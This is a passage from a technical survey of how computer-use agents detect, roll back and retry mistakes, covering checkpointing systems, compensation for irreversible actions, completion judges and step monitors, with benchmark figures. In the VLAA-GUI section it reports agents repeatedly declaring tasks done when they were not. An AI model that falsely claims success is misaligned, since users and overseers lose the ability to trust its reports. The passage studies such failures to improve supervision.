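An agent can also reset the computer to its starting state and repeat the recorded actions up to the chosen step. This removes side effects on the machine even if nobody knows what they were. However, the agent needs a starting state it can restore, and the process takes longer the more actions it has to repeat. Bang and colleagues rule this method out for most production websites and operating systems, which nobody can reset on demand.

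The same actions also don't always lead to the same result. A click that worked the first time may arrive before a page has loaded, or hit a new notification. When Bang and colleagues prepared their test, they kept only recorded runs that succeeded in three consecutive replays. This left 64.4% of the samples, even though the machines were isolated and the software waited ten seconds after each action. A supervisor that uses replay therefore has to compare the screen with the recording during the replay.

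### Restoring a saved copy

With a checkpoint, the agent doesn't have to find inverse actions, if the checkpoint includes everything the mistake changed. A copy of the files alone may not be enough. If software restores an old workbook while the spreadsheet program is open, the program still has the newer version in memory and may write it back at the next save. If only the program is restored, its memory refers to files that have since changed.

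*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's memory and files together. It runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment on a server, and exploits how little changes between steps. In the paper's tests, each step changed on average 12.2% of the agent's memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

DeltaBox saves the files by freezing the current layer of changes and putting an empty one on top. Later edits go into the new layer, so a rollback only has to switch back to the old set of layers. It saves the running program by keeping a frozen duplicate that shares unchanged memory with the original, and restores the program by starting a new copy from that duplicate. DeltaBox saves both while the agent is waiting for its model to answer, so saving doesn't delay the agent.

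The paper compares this with other methods, including two existing sandbox systems, CubeSandbox and E2B, and Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines:

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Files | Running programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 100 ms–1 s | 100 ms–1 s | Yes | No |
| Firecracker snapshot | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms | No | Yes |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | Yes | Yes |
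| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Yes | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms | Yes | Yes |

Copying the files, restarting the agent and replaying its actions took 14.2 seconds per restoration, and the replay took about half of that time. If DeltaBox has discarded the frozen duplicate to save memory, it loads the program from disk instead, which takes 9.3 milliseconds.

These times come from coding agents. DeltaBox leaves out the operating system's kernel and all files outside the task's repository, whereas a spreadsheet program also depends on the display system and on settings stored elsewhere. For a desktop agent, a snapshot of the whole virtual machine, as in Nguyen and colleagues' OSWorld experiment, is safer but slower. E2B reports about four seconds per gibibyte of memory, so a desktop with eight gibibytes would need roughly half a minute.

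Speed matters most if the agent saves after every action. A supervisor could instead save only before risky steps, such as overwriting a file, but it would have to recognize those steps in advance. If someone is using the computer, a full restoration would also erase whatever they had done since the checkpoint. UFO², which shares the user's machine, would have this problem.

### Restoring the agent's context as well

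After a rollback, the files may be back at step 10 while the agent's context, the record its model reads before each decision, still describes 30 steps of work. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, restore both. Each time the model makes a decision, their system records a checkpoint

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the agent's context and $s_t$ here is the state of its working folder, not a screenshot. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it looks through summaries of the earlier checkpoints and chooses one, $d_k$. It also writes a note $m$ about the failed attempt, covering such things as disproved assumptions and other approaches to try. The system adds the note to its collection $M$, restores the folder to $s_k$, and has the agent resume from

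$$c'_k = \mathrm{Inject}(c_k, M)$$

which is the old context plus all the notes so far. The earlier model outputs and tool results come from the log, so the system doesn't have to execute any action again.

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on engineering tasks in code and terminals, not on graphical programs. Their benchmark, MettleBench, has 82 tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. With GPT-5.4, an agent that could only continue from its current state completed 62.2% of the tasks, and one with AgentRewind completed 87.8%. The gain was modest on short tasks and much larger on medium and long ones. The team also resumed each of 50 stuck runs from the same point, both with and without AgentRewind. AgentRewind rescued 15 runs, while continuing without a rewind rescued 4.

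Partial restoration was much less effective:

| Version | Tasks completed | Average progress through requirements |
|---|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% | 81.4% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% | 63.5% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| No notes on failed attempts | 51.2% | 69.4% |

An agent that rewound its context but not its files did worse than one that never rewound. After the rewind, its context no longer matched the files. Without notes on the failed attempt, the agent was likely to repeat it.

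One task shows why an intermediate checkpoint can be better than a restart. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalog a set of images, including six deliberately damaged files that it was supposed to leave unchanged. It repaired the library correctly but ran the catalog program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. Without rewinding, the agent could recreate damaged files but not their original contents. An agent that restarted got the files back but lost its repairs, and failed in 26 further attempts. AgentRewind returned to just before the catalog step, kept the repairs, and finished the task.

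However, MettleBench suits this method well, because many of its tasks include operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, and because it reports the first unmet requirement after every failed submission. A desktop agent that exports the wrong sheet gets no such message. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks from another group, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting with notes lowered it to 70.8%.

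*Planarian* (2026) instead describes a system that restores an agent's environment but leaves its context alone, so that the agent remembers its failed attempts. AgentRewind's results suggest that short notes preserve the useful part of that memory and that the full record of a failed attempt can hinder the agent, though nobody has compared the two systems directly.

The Windows agent *COLA* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lets the user return to an earlier point in the agents' conversation, add advice and have the work continue from there. In the paper's example, the planning agent hands a mathematics question to a programming agent when a web search would have been quicker. The user returns to the planner's answer and recommends searching Wikipedia. COLA can run without interruption, ask for help when it runs into a problem, or pause for the user at every decision.

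The paper calls this a state rollback, but it describes only a return to an earlier state of the dialogue and no mechanism for restoring Windows or its files. The example didn't require one, because the agents only needed a better plan. If an agent had already saved a file in the wrong folder, correcting the plan would not move the file. The benchmark results don't show how well the feature works, because the team ran every test in the mode without user intervention.

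### Effects that no rollback reaches

A checkpoint can restore only what the system controls. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists remote services, payment systems, mailboxes and databases among the things outside the system's control. AgentRewind doesn't restore anything outside the working folder, and DeltaBox doesn't undo changes on other machines. Restoring a virtual machine to the moment before an agent sent an email removes the message from the local Sent folder but not from the recipient's inbox. The agent then has no local evidence that it sent the message, so it may send it again.

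Yang and colleagues classify actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Clearing a draft text field is reversible. A mistaken notification can only be compensated for, since the agent can send a correction but the recipient has still seen the first message. A completed financial settlement is irreversible. When a user requests a rollback, TaskVM shows which steps it can restore and marks those it can't compensate for automatically.

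Compensating for an action differs from restoring the earlier state because compensation leaves some effects in place. *POLAR* (2026) gives the usual definition from automated planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. A refund doesn't meet that standard. The customer gets the money back, but the bank statement shows two transactions, and the first may have caused an overdraft before the refund arrived.

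Database researchers developed the saga for such cases. It divides a long operation into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for all completed steps in reverse order. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) points out that other services can see and use the original effects until the compensation runs, and that some effects cannot be compensated. An agent's steps aren't known in advance, so somebody also has to determine the compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns against leaving this to a model's prompt, since the model can invent the inputs. It could, for example, send a refund to the wrong account.

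The alternative is to delay emails and other irreversible effects, as *Atomix* (2026) does, until the work that depends on them is ready to be made final. Its tests used 500 emails and web messages that should not have been sent because the surrounding operation failed or was abandoned. With compensation, 80% were still sent. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying let 40% through, because the repeated calls sent them again. Delaying messages works only if the software recognizes which actions are irreversible. When the researchers deliberately misclassified these actions, 60% got through. UFO's request for confirmation before sensitive actions has the same weakness.

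A desktop agent could apply the same idea by saving an email as a draft and sending it only after a completion check. Most websites offer no such option, so the services themselves would have to provide a remedy. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that services accept an identifier for the agent's task and be able to undo everything done under that identifier, but most of today's services were built for people who make few, deliberate requests.

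The agent may not know whether there is anything to undo. Suppose it clicks Pay and the page shows an error. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that the error doesn't prove that the payment failed, because the server may have processed the request before the connection broke. Clicking again could charge the user twice, while a refund request could be for a payment that never took place. Before retrying or requesting a refund, the agent should check the account's history for the order, and a supervisor should make it wait if the history may be out of date.

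## Regenerating the failed step and knowing when to stop

After a clean rollback, the actor has the same instruction, history and screen as before its mistake. A model that runs without randomness will then choose the same wrong action again. With some randomness it may choose another, but its chance of success is lower than its usual accuracy, because most of its errors occur on hard steps. Suppose one step in ten is hard, and an actor gets 98% of the easy steps right but only 20% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%. But about 82% of its errors come from hard steps, so a second attempt from the same input succeeds only about a third of the time:

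$$0.82 \times 0.20 + 0.18 \times 0.98 \approx 0.34$$

To do better, the actor needs information it lacked the first time, such as what it tried, what happened and why the supervisor objected.

### BacktrackAgent's reflector

When BacktrackAgent's checks reject an action, another trained model, the reflector, proposes a new one. Wu and colleagues define it as

$$a_t^{i+1} = R\big(g, h_t, s_t, A(s_t), (a_t^0, \dots, a_t^i), s_{t+1}^i\big)$$

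where $a_t^0$ is the actor's first choice, $i$ counts the retries, and $s_{t+1}^i$ is the page that resulted from the latest rejected action. The reflector therefore receives all the rejected actions for the step, but the result page only for the last one. Its prompt states that every earlier attempt has failed and requires an action that differs from all of them. BacktrackAgent allows three retries per step.

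In the coffee example, the reflector's list of rejected actions for the product page contains the plus sign and the extra-large cup, so it swipes up instead, which reveals the syrup options. The product page offers only 16 possible actions, so each rejection narrows the choice noticeably. On a desktop, where the actor can click any pixel, ruling out one click helps little unless the actor is also given the reason it was wrong. The judger outputs only yes or no, so the reflector has to infer the reason from the result page.

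The reflector also has to handle false alarms, where a correct action was rejected. Wu and colleagues trained it on 27,463 wrong actions and 51,945 correct ones. For the correct ones, the right answer was to repeat the rejected action, even though the reflector was prompted to give a different one.

Out of every 1,000 actions on Mobile3M, the checks rejected about 113, of which 85 were wrong and 28 were right. The reflector corrected 24 of the wrong actions and spoiled 8 of the right ones, for a net gain of 16. Wu and colleagues report that the reflector can correct 38.9% of the rejected actions, but that figure matches the data only if it counts right actions that the reflector kept as corrections. The reflector corrected 28% of the wrong actions.

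### Where to keep the failed attempts

Mobile-Agent-v2, a phone agent from 2024, also detects wrong or ineffective actions and generates new ones. According to Wu and colleagues, it leaves failed actions out of its history so that the agent doesn't follow them. UFO² gives its actor a list of past actions, so the actor may follow failed ones. But an agent with no record of a failed attempt can easily repeat it.

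BacktrackAgent avoids both problems by keeping only accepted actions in its history and giving the reflector the rejected attempts at the current step separately, labeled as failures. The AgentRewind experiments also support recording failed attempts, since that agent completed far fewer tasks without notes on them.

### A note with the reason for the rollback

A supervisor that can explain its objection can pass the explanation on. *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026) describes a way to do this while collecting training data for a web agent. A weaker model, the student, operates the website, and a stronger one, the teacher, reviews its work:

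1. The student carries out up to three actions without review.
2. The teacher looks at the screen before each action and at the final screen. It either accepts all the actions or names the first harmful one. Its prompt includes instructions to accept unusual or longer routes, and to accept an action if the harm is doubtful.
3. If the teacher names a harmful action, the software resets the website and replays the actions before it, so the student keeps its useful work.
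4. The teacher receives the restored screen with a note and chooses a corrective action. The student then continues from there.

The note contains the reason the previous attempt was just rolled back and a request for an action "that avoids repeating that mistake". If the agent has repeatedly clicked, scrolled or waited without making progress, the teacher must choose "a materially different strategy", such as using a search field instead of scrolling through a list. If the screen already meets the user's request, the teacher should declare the task done, because another click on a correct setting could undo it.

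The researchers then trained the student on the successful attempts and the teacher's corrections. In the final tests, the student worked without a teacher. It completed these percentages of tasks:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on expert demonstrations | With rollback data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Infinity | 15.8 | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| WebArena-Lite | 15.2 | 20.5 | 24.0 |
| Part of OSWorld | 23.5 | 27.2 | 40.2 |

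The results don't show how much the note contributed. Only 14% of the 9,183 training examples were the teacher's corrections. The rest were the student's own accepted actions, so much of the gain may come from having more successful attempts to learn from. An alternative method, in which the teacher corrects an attempt only after it ends, did worse on WebArena-Infinity (31.8%) but better on WebArena-Lite (26.8%).

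A separate experiment tested how often the teacher should review the student. With the teacher's help, the student completed 45.6% of 320 tasks when the teacher reviewed every action, 51.9% when it reviewed every three actions, and 50.6% when it reviewed every seven. The researchers chose three, although reviewing every seven completed only about four fewer tasks and needed 28% fewer calls to the teacher. A single action may give a reviewer too little evidence of progress. Waiting for several actions is safe only if the software can undo all of them, as it could on these resettable websites.

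### Changing the approach when retries fail

Another attempt at the same step won't help if the whole approach is wrong. VLAA-GUI's Loop Breaker therefore makes the actor change more as the evidence of a loop grows:

- After a repeated action without effect, the actor must switch to another mode of interaction, such as a keyboard shortcut instead of a click.
- If the same screen keeps coming back, the actor must change its strategy, for example from working through menus to editing the file with code.
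- If the model that reviews the trajectory calls for a change, the actor may not repeat the action and must find an alternative.

The reviewing model must explain what is going wrong, but its prompt forbids it from suggesting a specific action. GUI-Critic-R1 does propose an alternative action.

In the export task, an actor that has clicked File twice without effect might press Alt+F. If it keeps returning to the spreadsheet window, it could write a short script to convert the sheet. If it can't determine how to proceed, it can call VLAA-GUI's Search Agent, a model with web search that returns a short text tutorial.

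Han and colleagues measured the share of steps the agent spent in loops. With the Loop Breaker, that share fell from 4.9% to 2.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 3.2% to 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Loops took up few steps even without it, although they can still cause individual tasks to fail.

### Rejecting claims of success without evidence

At the start of a task, VLAA-GUI's actor writes one to three success criteria, which can concern a button's label, a switch's position or a file name in a list. If the user has asked for an exact value, the actor marks the corresponding criterion for a stricter check. At every step, it updates the status of each criterion using only visible evidence.

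The separate completion judge then applies strict rules. If the user asked for the color #00FF00, the judge must find that exact value on the screen or in the record of the attempt, not just a green that looks right. If the task includes saving or sending something, the judge needs visible confirmation that it happened. The judge is instructed to prefer false alarms to missed errors, and ordinary program code overrules an approval if the judge also lists missing steps or uses phrases such as "not sure". After a rejection, the actor receives the reason and a list of the missing evidence.

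In one OSWorld task, a user asks the agent to make the slide numbers in a presentation red. The actor edits one master slide, a template that controls how other slides look, and declares the task done. The judge rejects the claim because the number is still gray and the file is unsaved. The actor then calls the Search Agent, learns that a presentation can have several master slides, and finds a second one. It changes the color on both and again declares the task done. The judge rejects this claim too because the file is still unsaved, and accepts the result only after the actor presses Ctrl+S.

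But the check catches only some false claims. On 361 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 100 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly declared success 105 times without the check and 91 times with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the number fell from 102 to 100. Even with the check, 92% of Sonnet's failed tasks and 86% of Gemini's ended in a false claim of success. Han and colleagues point out that a plausible screen can hide wrong file contents or an unfinished save, which a stricter reading of the same screenshot wouldn't reveal.

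### What the two modules add

With Claude Opus 4.6, VLAA-GUI completed 77.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a score that newer models have since passed without a framework. It completed 61.0% of the tasks in Windows Agent Arena with Gemini 3 Flash. Both runs had a limit of 100 steps.

To measure the contribution of each module, Han and colleagues removed them one at a time. The last two columns give the change in percentage points on OSWorld from including the module:

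| Model | Step limit | Full system | Completion check | Loop Breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 64.1% | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 71.1% | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 71.7% | +2.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 43.2% | −11.3 | −6.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 63.1% | −2.9 | +4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 68.8% | +1.4 | +1.8 |

One percentage point is fewer than four tasks, so the smaller effects could be due to chance. The stronger model, Sonnet, benefited from the completion check at every step limit but gained little from the Loop Breaker at 100 steps, because it seldom got stuck and could usually recover without help. Gemini 3 Flash was more prone to loops and gained more from the Loop Breaker, provided it had at least 50 steps.

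The effects were larger on Windows Agent Arena. At 100 steps, Gemini 3 Flash completed 51.3% of tasks without the completion check, 55.8% without the Loop Breaker, and 61.0% with the full system. Han and colleagues also added both modules and the Search Agent to another agent, CoAct-1. Its success rate on 60 OSWorld tasks rose from 65.1% to 70.3%, a gain of about three tasks.

### How retries exhaust a step budget

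Under the 15-step limit, the completion check reduced Gemini's false claims of success from 63 to 28, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks. Looking for evidence, changing approach and consulting the Search Agent used steps that the agent needed for the task. On the 60-task subset, which had a 100-step limit, adding only the completion check to a basic version of the agent raised the average number of actions from 16.8 to 27.3.

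A rough formula shows how quickly corrections add up. Suppose a task needs $n$ correct steps, each attempt at a step is right with probability $p$, and undoing a wrong action takes $r$ further actions. On average, the actor makes $(1-p)/p$ failed attempts per step, so the expected number of actions is

$$E = n\left(1 + \frac{1-p}{p}(1+r)\right)$$

For an eight-step export with $p = 0.8$ and one action to undo each mistake, the formula gives 12 actions. With 2.7 actions per mistake, BEAP-Agent's average for returning to a valid state, it gives about 15. The formula assumes that the supervisor catches every error immediately and never raises a false alarm. If the supervisor rejects an action before execution, the retry adds a model call but no action on the computer.

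Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, observed the effect on smartphones. They gave GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini 75 everyday tasks in 25 Android apps, with a limit of ten steps per attempt. Each model attempted every task twice, once with only the screen's text and once with a screenshot as well. In 150 attempts each, wrong predictions caused 17 failures for GPT-4o and 10 for o4-mini, but o4-mini ran out of steps 10 times, compared with once for GPT-4o.

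Zhang and colleagues observed that o4-mini corrected itself more often, though their category for running out of steps also includes loops and correct but slow routes. Even o4-mini's successful attempts took 7.2 steps on average, which left room for only one or two corrections. It completed 31.3% of the tasks, compared with 29.3% for GPT-4o, so o4-mini's better predictions brought little benefit under the step limit.

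### How well agents recover from their own errors

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* presents GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark that places an agent in the middle of a failing attempt. The researchers started with about 1,500 failed OSWorld attempts by 12 agents. Human experts found the step that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes. In each of the 1,216 test cases, software replays an attempt through the wrong step and up to five of the steps after it. The tested agent then takes over with that history and has to complete the task.

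The benchmark measures whether the agent's first written thought recognizes the error and whether it goes on to complete the task. The table shows a selection of the agents:

| Agent | Notices the error | Completes the task, depth 0 | Completes the task, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 23.4% | 11.2% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 34.6% | 55.8% | 29.1% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 25.9% |
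| RoTS-32B | 58.8% | 49.7% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 55.1% | 33.5% |

At depth 5, the attempt has continued for five steps after the wrong one. The researchers describe depth 0 in one place as the moment right after the error and in another as a history without any error, so the drop between the two columns may include the effect of the error itself. Early detection still matters, because success also falls between depths 1 and 5, for example from 46.1% to 33.5% for Qwen3-VL-Plus.

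An agent can detect an error and still fail to repair it. GPT-5.1 detected about as many errors alone as with Jedi-7B, a small model that finds the right place to click, but it completed more than twice as many tasks with Jedi-7B.

Agents also recovered from some kinds of error much more often than others. They completed 42.6% of the tasks after an action that had no effect, 43.1% after using the wrong button or menu item, 28.6% after skipping a necessary step, and 12.7% after working on the wrong file, column or slide. In the export task, the click on File that does nothing is the first kind of error, and exporting Q2 instead of Q3 resembles the last.

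The researchers also trained their own model, RoTS-32B, to recover from errors. They had agents attempt 20,000 tasks, returned to steps where the agents had gone wrong, and generated new continuations with written advice on what to change. In a test with Qwen3-VL-Plus, this kind of advice raised the success rate after an error only slightly, from 44.3% to 46.1%.

A smaller model improved more with examples of recovering from agents' mistakes than with examples of people correcting their own. With human demonstrations that included such corrections, it completed 16.1% of OSWorld tasks. Replacing the corrections with recoveries from agents' errors raised this to 18.8%.

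Too many recovery examples made the smaller model less successful, however. When the researchers also used their own data for the ordinary steps, the model completed 18.5% of OSWorld tasks with no recovery examples, 21.4% when they made up a tenth of the training data, and 14.8% when they made up three tenths. RoTS itself sometimes makes unnecessary corrections. In a search for discounted shirts, it mistook a page that was still loading for the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from there.

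### A combined procedure

The following procedure combines these methods. As in BacktrackAgent, the actor receives a list of failed attempts at the current step, but the list also includes the supervisor's reasons for rejecting them. After too many failures or signs of a loop, the actor has to change its strategy, as in VLAA-GUI. If the new strategy fails too, the agent asks the user.

```
failed = []              # rejected attempts at this step, with reasons
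tries = 0
new_strategy = false     # must the actor change its approach?

while steps remain in the budget:
    action, expected = propose(goal, history, screen, failed, new_strategy)

    if action is "done":
        ok, reason = check_completion(goal, history, screen)
        if ok: return "complete"
        add reason to history          # which evidence is missing

    else:
        ok, reason = check_before(goal, history, screen, action)
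        if ok:
            save a checkpoint
            execute action, wait for the screen to settle
            ok, reason = check_after(goal, history, old_screen,
                                     action, expected, screen)
            if ok:
                add action to history
                failed = [], tries = 0
                new_strategy = looping(history)
                continue
            roll back
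            if the earlier state is not confirmed: return ask_user(reason)

    add (action, reason) to failed
    tries = tries + 1
    if tries == max_tries:
        if new_strategy: return ask_user(failed)
        new_strategy = true, tries = 0

return ask_user("out of steps")
```

Setting `max_tries` to four would match BacktrackAgent's three retries after the first attempt. The list of failed attempts is kept when the strategy changes, so the actor can still avoid those routes. The agent should ask the user before making a payment, sending a message or doing anything else that the rollback can't reverse.

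## When checking and retrying improves an agent, and what it costs

A supervisor raises an agent's success rate only if it corrects more actions than it spoils. Both numbers depend on how often the actor is wrong, so a supervisor that helps a weak actor can harm a strong one.

### The net gain per step

Let $e$ be the share of the actor's actions that are wrong, $r$ the share of wrong actions that the supervisor flags, and $c$ the share of flagged errors that the retry corrects. On the other side, let $f$ be the share of correct actions that the supervisor flags, and $d$ the share of these false alarms in which the retry replaces a correct action with a wrong one. The share of correct actions then changes by

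$$\Delta = e\,r\,c - (1-e)\,f\,d$$

Wu and colleagues published the numbers needed to work this out for BacktrackAgent, the phone agent that checks each action against the page it leads to. On the Mobile3M recordings, the rates are:

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's error rate, $e$ | 8.48% flagged + 10.98% missed | 19.46% |
| Errors flagged, $r$ | 8.48 / 19.46 | 43.58% |
| Flagged errors repaired, $c$ | 2.37 / 8.48 | 27.9% |
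| Correct actions flagged, $f$ | 2.81 / 80.54 | 3.5% |
| False alarms that spoil the action, $d$ | 0.78 / 2.81 | 27.8% |

The net gain is therefore 2.37 − 0.78 = 1.59 points. With the published recovery rate, which counts harmless false alarms as repairs, the gain would be about 2.5 points. The lower figure is closer to the ablation results, in which checking and retrying improved the choice of target by 1.72 points and the text by 1.52.

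Small gains in accuracy per step add up over a task. If ten steps must all be right and errors are independent, the chance of success rises from $0.8054^{10}$, or 11.5%, to $0.8213^{10}$, or 14.0%. Mobile3M tasks average 4.8 steps, for which the same calculation predicts a gain of 3.5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues measured a gain of 3.95 points in the share of tasks where every action matched the recorded one.

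According to the formula, doubling the share of flagged errors that the retry repairs would add 2.37 points at BacktrackAgent's error rate, while eliminating false alarms would add only 0.78.

### The break-even point

Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the error rate at which the supervisor makes no difference:

$$e^* = \frac{f\,d}{r\,c + f\,d}$$

With BacktrackAgent's other rates, the supervisor breaks even when the actor is wrong on 7.4% of its steps. If an actor is wrong on 2% of its steps, the same supervisor would lower its step accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and its success on ten-step tasks from 82% to 76%. For this actor, eliminating false alarms would help about four times as much as doubling the repair rate.

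In practice, the other rates would change along with the actor. A better actor makes fewer obvious mistakes, so those that remain are probably harder to detect. For example, it may no longer confuse Print with Save As but still click Save with the wrong sheet selected. Harder-to-detect mistakes would lower $r$ and raise the break-even point. But if the same model also handles the retry, it should repair more of the errors it is told about, which would raise $c$. It may also recognize a false alarm and repeat its original action, which would lower $d$. A supervisor trained on one actor's mistakes may also be less accurate at judging another's.

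The way an agent retries also affects its success rate. Bang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B return to an earlier state on OSWorld and continue from there. Without this recovery procedure, it completed 39.4% of tasks. With it, the agent completed 44.3% when the recovery prompt contained only the history up to the earlier state, but 40.5% when the prompt also contained the steps that had gone wrong. Both runs used the same actor and benchmark, so the difference reflects how well the agent recovered.

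### The same calculation for whole tasks

A formula for single steps leaves out what an interruption does to the rest of the attempt. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, therefore compare whole tasks with and without a supervisor. If a share $p$ of tasks fails without one, and the supervisor rescues a share $R$ of these but ruins a share $D$ of the tasks that would have succeeded, the success rate changes by

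$$\Delta_{\text{task}} = p\,R - (1-p)\,D$$

and the supervisor helps only if $p > D/(R+D)$.

The test used agents that answer questions and use tools, not agents that operate a screen. At each step, a small critic model estimated how likely the attempt was to fail. If the estimate was high enough, the software either undid the last action or added a warning to the agent's context. Given one step from a failing attempt and one from a successful attempt, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time.

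Even so, the interventions sometimes greatly reduced success rates. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, undoing actions reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. GLM-4.7's rate fell by at most two points from 70%, and Qwen-3-8B's fell by two to four points from 57%. The only clear gain was on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, where the warnings raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

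Nearly all the harm on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, in attempts where the agent would have answered correctly right away. After a single rollback, the agent often gave up a correct answer and started searching, which set off further alarms. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in the first two steps. Desktop tasks are rarely finished in two steps, so this problem may affect them less.

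Better prediction would not have helped much. If the critic had intervened only in attempts that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running every task twice and always picking the better result would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points, but no real judge picks perfectly. On a desktop, the second attempt also needs a clean copy of the machine.

Vasudev and colleagues suggest running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the supervisor before deploying it. In their pilot on ALFWorld, 89% of tasks failed without the critic. Adding it rescued 12% of those tasks and ruined 56% of the others. At those rates, the critic helps only if more than 82% of tasks fail without it, so the pilot correctly predicted a gain. But a pilot this small gives only a rough estimate, because with a success rate of about 11%, only about five of the 50 tasks in each run could be ruined.

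### Time and money

BacktrackAgent takes 1.94 seconds per step, compared with 1.00 for its actor alone, mostly because of the judger. The reflector adds an average of 0.13 seconds because it runs only after a rejection. These times exclude executing and undoing actions, since the result pages came from the dataset. On a live computer, the agent would also have to undo an action each time the judger wrongly rejected it.

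Improving an agent's existing supervisor can take fewer resources than adding a supervisor to an agent that has none. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined 223 failed OSWorld-Verified attempts by an agent with a conventional post-execution check. They traced 61 of the failures to wrong judgments by the supervisor. In 43 of these, it misread what changed on the screen, and in the other 18 it described the changes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

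Their replacement splits the check into two stages. In the first, ordinary code compares the screenshots and draws numbered boxes around the regions that changed. A model then describes each change and discards irrelevant ones, such as a clock updating. The model is given the location of the click but not its purpose, so it can't simply report the change the click was meant to produce. In the second stage, the model receives the intended action and judges whether it succeeded.

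Compared with the conventional check, the new check raised the average success rate across four actor models by 5.9 points on OSWorld-Verified and 5.0 points on Windows Agent Arena, while tasks took 15.8% and 13.3% longer. These gains were not measured against an agent without a supervisor. Kimi K2.5, the strongest of the four models, went from 52.4% to 59.7% on OSWorld-Verified, but in another group's test, described below, it completed 60.1% of OSWorld tasks on its own. The setups differ, but much of the gain may have come from removing harm that the planner and the original supervisor had caused.

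A supervisor can also look for evidence outside the screenshots by opening files or querying the system. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes such a verifier, which makes tens of model and tool calls per attempt, about ten times as many as a single-call judge. The paper describes it as better suited to selecting training data than to supervising an agent at work.

### Checking only some of the steps

Most steps are easy, so checking all of them wastes effort and risks false alarms. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model by default and calls a large one when either of two monitors raises an alarm.

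The stuck monitor is a small text classifier that checks for repetition and lack of progress. It reads the actor's last few explanations and actions but no screenshots, so it uses little enough compute to run at every step. If its score exceeds a threshold, the large model chooses the next action.

The milestone monitor looks for points where the actor seems to have completed a meaningful part of the task. It also reads the user's instruction, since the same action can be a milestone in one task and irrelevant in another. At each milestone, the large model receives a record of everything since the last milestone it approved, with screenshots from both. It judges whether the steps advance the task and whether the screen shows what the user wanted. If either check fails, the large model takes over from the small one.

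On OSWorld, this combination came close to the large model's success rate for much less money:

| System | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Steps taken by the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B alone | 43.3% | $0.022 | none |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | 60.1% | $0.132 | all |
| EvoCUA-8B and Kimi K2.5, with monitors | 58.2% | $0.051 | 40.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 58.1% | $0.881 | all |
| EvoCUA-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with monitors | 55.4% | $0.224 | 39.4% |

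Checking at fixed intervals worked less well than using the monitors. Wei and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 check the agent's work every three, five or seven steps. With the best of these intervals, the agent completed 55.1% of the tasks at about $0.07 each. On WebArena's web tasks, which take only about ten steps, an agent with GPT-5.2 as the large model completed 52.5% with fixed checks and 58.8% with the monitors.

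None of the combinations did better than its large model alone. The monitors therefore save money, but these results don't show that supervision can improve a strong actor. Much of the gain over EvoCUA-8B must come from using a better model for 40% of the steps. The stuck monitor is more reliable than the milestone monitor. Measured against labels from a large language model, 91% of its alarms were correct and it found 92% of the stuck steps, while the corresponding figures for the milestone monitor were 59% and 65%. Both monitors read only the actor's own account, so if the actor wrongly states that it has selected sheet Q3, the account contains nothing to trigger an alarm.

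*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) tested selective intervention without a larger model. It used small models that can run locally, and these responded poorly to written feedback. After a warning that it was in a loop, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time. After a rejected claim of success, it made the same claim again 73.4% of the time. A completion check modeled on VLAA-GUI's lowered the model's success rate on OSWorld from 35.3% to 34.2%.

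The same model could often produce a useful action if asked several times. CANDID asks again in only two situations. When the agent is in a loop, it samples four new actions, discards those that would continue the loop, and has the model choose among the rest. When the agent declares the task done, it samples four more answers and accepts the claim only if they all agree. This raised the success rate to 38.8% and added 10% to the time per task, averaged over five runs.

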